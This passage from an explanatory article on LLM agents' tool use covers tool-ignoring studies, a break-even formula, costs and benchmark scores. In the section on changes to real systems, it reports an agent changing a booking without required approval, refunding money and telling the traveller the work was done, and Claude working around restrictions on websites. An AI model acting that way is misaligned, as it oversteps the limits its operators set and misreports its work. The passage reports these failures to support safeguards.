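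The decline wasn't universal. The judge preferred the solutions with Python for Claude Opus 4 and, by a narrow margin, for o4-mini, the two models whose accuracy had risen most. Missing steps are also an imperfect measure, because a program that checks every possible case can settle a problem without following the reference proof. The missing steps may not matter if a warehouse needs only the right stock levels, but they do if an auditor needs the reasons or the program checked only some of the cases. GPT-5 was the newest model in the study, so the result may not hold for models from late 2026.

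### Results that the agent doesn't use

Models can also call a tool without using what it returns. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied six open models that answer questions about images and can crop and enlarge part of an image. They compared each model's accuracy with and without the tool, then replaced every crop with one from a random part of the same image.

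On the V* test, DeepEyes scored 83.3% both with and without the tool. With random crops it scored 83.8%, so the content of the crops made almost no difference to its accuracy. Mini-o3, by contrast, fell from 87.8% to 23.6% with random crops, often because it detected that they were wrong and kept calling the tool until it reached the call limit. Making it answer at the limit recovered only part of the loss.

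Wang and colleagues tested a single call by keeping everything up to that call the same and changing only the crop it returned. They measured the right answer's lead, which is its probability minus that of the most likely wrong answer. In DeepEyes, the lead grew by an average of 0.41 after a real crop and 0.36 after a random one, so most of the increase came from making a call, whatever it returned. For 81% of DeepEyes's calls, the choice of crop changed the lead by less than 0.01.

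The figure for Qwen3-VL-8B was 56%, but often for a different reason. In 64% of its calls, the right answer was already ahead by more than 0.95, so the model didn't need the crop. An ignored result and an unnecessary call can look alike in a trace, but the model's confidence before the call helps distinguish them.

The study covers small open models and one kind of visual tool, so it doesn't show how often leading agents ignore text or code output. A developer can run the same test on any tool, for example by changing an interpreter's result from 22 to 23 and checking whether the final answer changes to match. The replacement should be plausible, since a good model may rightly reject an absurd result.

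### Changes to real systems

When chain-of-thought prompting fails, it can only give a wrong answer, but an agent can also change real systems. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

In one ThinkingBox task, a traveller asks to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. Microsoft found that Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. It also refunded money, marked the support ticket as solved and told the traveller the work was done. A grader who checked only whether the traveller got the room would have passed these runs. After the training described above, the model left the booking and payments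 alone in all 20 attempts.

The table lists eight common failures, with a test to confirm each one.

| Failure | Sign in the trace | Confirming test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost state | An old figure reappears after a later step has changed it | Insert the current state just before that step and rerun | Store the state in variables or a database, and show the current values at each step |
| Skipped step | The trace jumps over a line, or has too few calls | Carry out only the missing step and let the run continue | Number the steps, or loop over them in code |
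| Arithmetic slip | The inputs and the operation are right but the result is wrong | Recalculate that line and rerun with the right result | Use an interpreter for the calculation |
| Silent formalization error | The code runs without an error, but applies the wrong rule | Run it on a small case with a known answer, such as the bin log | Keep such cases as permanent tests, and compare independent translations |
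| Rejected call | An error or empty lookup, after which the agent continues as if the call had worked | Correct the call by hand and resume the run | Clarify the tool's format, and make the agent deal with each error before it continues |
| Ignored result | The tool returns the right value, but the answer contradicts it | Replace the result with another plausible value and see whether the answer changes | Have software copy the result directly into the answer |
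| Early stop | The agent gives a final answer with lines or required changes still to do | Tell it to continue, with no other hint, and check whether it had reached a token or call limit | Have software check that every item is complete before it accepts the answer |
| Side effect | A call changes a record that the task didn't mention, or makes a change without approval | Compare the whole database before and after the run | Limit what the agent can change, and require approval for changes that are hard to reverse |

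## Deciding which steps to hand to a tool

Moving a calculation from prose into code prevents arithmetic slips, but the model may write the wrong program or a tool call may fail. Whether the move is worthwhile depends largely on how many steps the code replaces.

### A break-even rule

Suppose part of a task consists of n exact steps in a row, and a model working in prose gets each one right with probability p. Its chance of getting them all right is pⁿ. With a tool, the model has to formalize the steps correctly, with probability f, and then get through its calls without an error, with probability c. If the tool always calculates correctly, it is the better choice when

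f × c > pⁿ.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(p), which is negative, gives the number of steps:

n > ln(f × c) / ln(p).

The right-hand side is the horizon formula again, with the tool's chance of success as the required success rate. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Correct formalization (f) | Error-free calls (c) | Tool succeeds | Tool is better from, at 99% per step | Tool is better from, at 99.9% per step |
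|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.97 | 82.45% | 20 steps | 193 steps |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | 85.00% | 17 steps | 163 steps |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 92.15% | 9 steps | 82 steps |

In the first row, where each step is 99% accurate, a chain is slightly more accurate than the tool at 19 steps (82.6%) and slightly less accurate at 20 (81.8%). Eliminating every failed call would lower the break-even point only to 17 steps, because most of the tool's failures come from wrong programs.

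The rule applies to the exact steps, not necessarily to the whole task. If the model also has to judge whether each note reports damaged goods, and does this equally well with or without the tool, the accuracy of those judgements multiplies both sides by the same number and cancels out.

Misreadings that affect both methods cancel out too, so f shouldn't include them. Suppose the model misreads the rule for corrections 10% of the time, whether it writes prose or code. The chain's chance of success is then 0.9 × pⁿ. If the tool's overall success rate is still 82.45%, the tool becomes more accurate at 9 steps rather than 20. A developer who counts every wrong program against the tool, but assumes the model never misreads the task when it writes a chain, will use tools too rarely.

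The rule also assumes that one program handles all the steps, so c doesn't depend on the number of steps. An agent that makes a separate call for each step has to get n calls right, and the condition becomes f × cⁿ > pⁿ. If each call works 97% of the time and each prose step 99%, the tool is less accurate however many steps there are. If calls work 99.9% of the time instead, the tool is more accurate for tasks of 18 steps or more. Typing a long log into the program has a similar effect, since each line is another chance to miscopy a figure.

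The rule assumes that p is constant and that neither method recovers from mistakes. The horizons measured in earlier tests imply error rates from about one in 40 steps to one in 10,000, which would put the break-even point in the first row between 8 and about 1,930 steps. The formula therefore gives only a first estimate, which developers can check by running both methods on real tasks of several lengths.

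### Cost, delay and checking

The more accurate method isn't always worth its price. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a survey, describe a general objective for agents, which is to maximise the expected value of

task reward − λ × cost.

Cost can include the number of calls, delay, fees and risk, and λ sets its weight. With cost included in the break-even rule, a tool is worth using when its lead in accuracy, multiplied by the value of a right answer, exceeds its extra cost. If a right answer is worth $2 and the tool costs 10 cents more, the tool needs a lead of 5 percentage points. In the first row of the table, at 99% accuracy per step, that raises the break-even point from 20 steps to 26.

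Using a tool can also cost less. In the earlier example of a 400-line log with many corrections, a chain of thought needed about 164,000 tokens and a program about 8,000. At the price of $40 per million output tokens listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the chain's output costs $6.56 and the program's costs $0.32.

Rereading the history at every call can also make up much of an agent's cost. For Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens across the firm's Intelligence Index, a set of benchmarks. These totals don't separate runs with tools from runs without. On average, each task took 44 minutes and cost $26.54. At Anthropic's prices, all the output would cost $11,000. The input would cost about $226,000 at full price, but only $5,700 at the discounted price for text the provider has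 already processed. A developer budgeting for an agent therefore needs to know how much of its input will qualify for the discount.

People can also test a program. Suppose a developer tries each program on a small case with a known answer, such as the bin log, which catches half of the faulty programs, and the model then fixes those. The chance of a correct formalization rises from 85% to 92.5%, and the break-even point falls from 20 steps to 11. A program that passes can also process next month's log without another formalization. Any remaining fault will recur every month, so the first check deserves more care than it would for a single answer.

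### What tools add to current frontier models

Anthropic has tested some of its models with and without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 points |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 points |

The first pair of scores comes from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on Anthropic's tests. The second comes from a commenter's list in *System Card*, a Hacker News thread about Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. The gain appears to have shrunk, but 2.4 points is too little to establish a trend from two models.

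The scores also don't show how much an interpreter contributes. Mythos Preview could search the web, fetch pages, run code and call tools from within a program. The software also compacted the context every 50,000 tokens, which allowed a run to use up to 3 million tokens in total. The gain could therefore come from looking up facts, running calculations or using more tokens.

With search, the model might also find the exam's answers online, which can't happen with an interpreter that has no internet access. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam and had Claude Opus 4.6 review every transcript. If a model had found the exam's answer to a question online, Anthropic marked its response wrong.

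Announcements from late 2026 often give a model's score only with tools or only without them. Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2 lists scores on Humanity's Last Exam only with tools: 74.2% for Fable 5.2, 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also gives only the 57.2% score with tools. For some other benchmarks, the companies report only scores without tools. Anthropic does this for Fable 5.2 on reading charts (73.4%), and OpenAI does it for GPT-6 Astra on finding items on a screen (92.7%).

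Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The score with tools therefore rose by nearly 10 points between Mythos 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November. Without a score for Fable 5.2 without tools, we can't tell whether it knows more, reasons better or uses its tools better.

The gains on this exam are also a poor guide to the gains on structured tasks. Running code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 3% to 100% on Koplow and colleagues' largest logic puzzles, which need thousands of exact checks. Many of the exam's questions depend more on specialist knowledge, which an interpreter can't supply.

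### Separating search from code in a small agent

In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the tools separately, though with much weaker models. They gave Qwen3-8B web search, a Python interpreter and a file reader, and tested it with thinking mode on and off.

In another arrangement, one copy of the model planned the work and three others each handled one tool. On every turn, software gave the planner a short summary of the steps so far instead of the full history. The table shows accuracy on four tests. GAIA contains tasks for assistants with tools, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, AIME is a maths competition, and MuSiQue asks questions that combine several facts. The times are averages over these tests and a sample from Humanity's Last Exam, on which none of these setups scored above 4%.

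| Setup | GAIA | GPQA | AIME | MuSiQue | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools, thinking off | 4.8% | 44.9% | 18.3% | 4.0% | 2.3 |
| No tools, thinking on | 8.5% | 50.0% | 36.7% | 6.0% | 3.0 |
| Tools, thinking off | 15.2% | 39.9% | 20.0% | 10.5% | 21.8 |
| Tools, thinking on | 21.8% | 45.5% | 40.0% | 13.0% | 24.8 |
| Planner and helpers, planner thinking | 23.0% | 58.6% | 55.0% | 14.0% | 8.5 |

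With thinking off, tools tripled the score on GAIA but lowered it by 5 points on GPQA, and the model took over nine times as long per question. Thinking raised the score on all four tests and added less than a second. On AIME, the model solved one more problem out of 60 with tools alone and 11 more with thinking alone.

Żywot and colleagues then removed parts of the planner's system one at a time. They did not test the system without the file reader on AIME, GPQA or MuSiQue.

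| Part removed | GAIA | GPQA | AIME | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 58.6% | 55.0% | 14.0% |
| Web search | 13.3% | 57.1% | 58.3% | 4.0% |
| File reader | 16.4% | | | |
| Python | 21.2% | 59.6% | 60.0% | 15.5% |
| Summary of earlier steps | 21.8% | 50.5% | 36.7% | 18.0% |

Search and the file reader provided most of the benefit of tools. Removing Python lowered the GAIA score by only three of 165 questions, and scores on the other three tests rose slightly. This is weak evidence against using code for stock records, because none of these tests focuses on long runs of exact steps. A single score "with tools" is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't separate the contribution of each tool.

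On AIME, the planner's system scored 55.0% and the model thinking without tools scored 36.7%. The 18-point gain probably came from how the software organised the prompts rather than from tools. When the planner could think, it made no tool calls on AIME, and without the summary its score fell to 36.7%.

### When a tool helped and when it hurt

Individual runs show what the tools changed. One MuSiQue question asks for the castle in the city where the performer of *Never Too Loud* was formed. Without tools, Qwen3-8B guessed London and answered "Tower of London". With search, its first three queries returned nothing useful, but it then identified the band as Danko Jones, from Toronto, and found the right answer, Casa Loma. Another question came with a spreadsheet of land plots and asked whether a route could visit every eligible plot once and return to the start. The file reader extracted the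 grid and a program checked the routes, which the model could not have done without seeing the file.

Tools did harm when the model relied on a bad result instead of its own correct knowledge. In one case, the model had the right value for an identifier, but a search returned a different one, and the Python helper used the wrong value in its calculation. In another, every search came back empty and the model gave no answer, although without tools it had answered correctly from memory. In the break-even rule, c therefore has to cover wrong information from a tool as well as failed calls, because a search engine, unlike an interpreter, can return a wrong result for a correctly written request.

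Thinking could prevent wasted calls. When asked about a line in an online video, the model without thinking called a video-analysis tool that didn't exist, got nothing back, and repeated the call until it had used all 15 turns. With thinking, it reasoned that it had no such tool and found the line with one web search. Yin and colleagues found that reasoning can make models invent more tools, so this case doesn't establish a general rule.

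Across all the tests, thinking reduced the planner's average tool calls per question from 2.7 to 1.1 and added only 0.6 seconds. On GPQA, total calls fell from 72 to 5 while accuracy rose from 42.4% to 58.6%, so most of the calls were unnecessary for a model that reasoned first. On MuSiQue, where the model needs to look up facts, the number of calls stayed high.

But thinking also led the model to skip tool calls it needed. In one run, it did a calculation in its reasoning and got it wrong, although the model without thinking had used Python and got it right. In another, it decided that an online document was inaccessible and didn't try to open it.

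### Letting software or the model choose

Instead of fixing the method in advance, a developer can have a program or a model choose one for each task. This could raise accuracy because chains and tools often fail on different problems, as LINC and chain-of-thought prompting did on FOLIO. But choosing well is difficult. *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (2024) reports that model-written code doesn't always beat reasoning in text, even on tasks that a correct program would solve every time. The choice between code and text also varied with the difficulty of the task and the size of the model, and larger models sometimes did worse. One possible explanation is that a larger model is more willing to attempt a long calculation in prose.

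*CodeSteer* (2025) uses a second model, trained for the purpose, to guide the one doing the task:

1. The guide chooses code or text for the first attempt. For multiplication, it might choose text for small numbers and code for large ones.
2. The task model answers. It then writes and runs a separate program to check its answer, and the guide receives the result. Another check estimates whether the original code is sophisticated enough for the task.
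3. The guide accepts the answer, asks for a better program or switches methods.

The check on the code matters because a program can run without computing the answer, like the programs described earlier that only printed an answer from the model's reasoning. In Game 24, where the player must make 24 from a set of numbers, the guide may prompt for a more thorough symbolic method. In BoxLift, a planning task, it may switch back to text after several programs have failed. Unlike the guide, the G-STEP gate couldn't switch methods.

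The model that wrote the answer also writes the checking program, so it can make the same mistake in both. For example, if both programs handle a correction to the bin log by subtracting 3 from A at the end, the incorrect answer 22, 10, 5 will pass the check.

A model can also learn to manage its own use of code. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues compared how models reason with a code interpreter. All the models divided problems into smaller steps, but the stronger ones more often checked intermediate results, revised failed attempts and worked backwards from the goal. Adding examples of these behaviours to the training data improved two of the three models tested. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 10.7% at the reinforcement learning stage, but Qwen3-8B did worse than with standard training.

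### Reasoning between tool calls

An agent that uses tools still needs reasoning to decide what to do with each result, which the break-even rule misses because it treats a chain and a tool as alternatives. C and Yashwanth, in *Compositional Investigation* (ICML, 2026), tested this on bugs in microservices, small programs that together run a larger application. An agent had to gather evidence, connect events across the services, find the faulty code and edit it. Software then tried to reproduce the bug, so the grade didn't depend on a judge model.

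All three models with reasoning repaired all five bugs, while each of the three without it repaired only one. Most of the failed runs never finished. The best comparison is between two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast with the same base model, which scored 5 out of 5 with reasoning and 1 out of 5 without. C and Yashwanth conclude that reasoning lets the agent commit to a finding and move on to the next stage, rather than simply making each step more accurate. The model that called a nonexistent video tool 15 times failed in a similar way.

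Five bugs are too few to measure the size of the effect. A model that could repair only 55% of such bugs would still fix five in a row about one time in 20. The two versions of Grok differed on four bugs, all in favour of reasoning. If reasoning made no difference, that would happen by chance one time in 16. The other models' results also favour reasoning, but they come from the same five bugs, so they add less evidence than 30 separate incidents would. A developer could repeat the test by running one agent with reasoning on and off, with the same tools and turn limit, and counting unfinished runs separately from wrong repairs.
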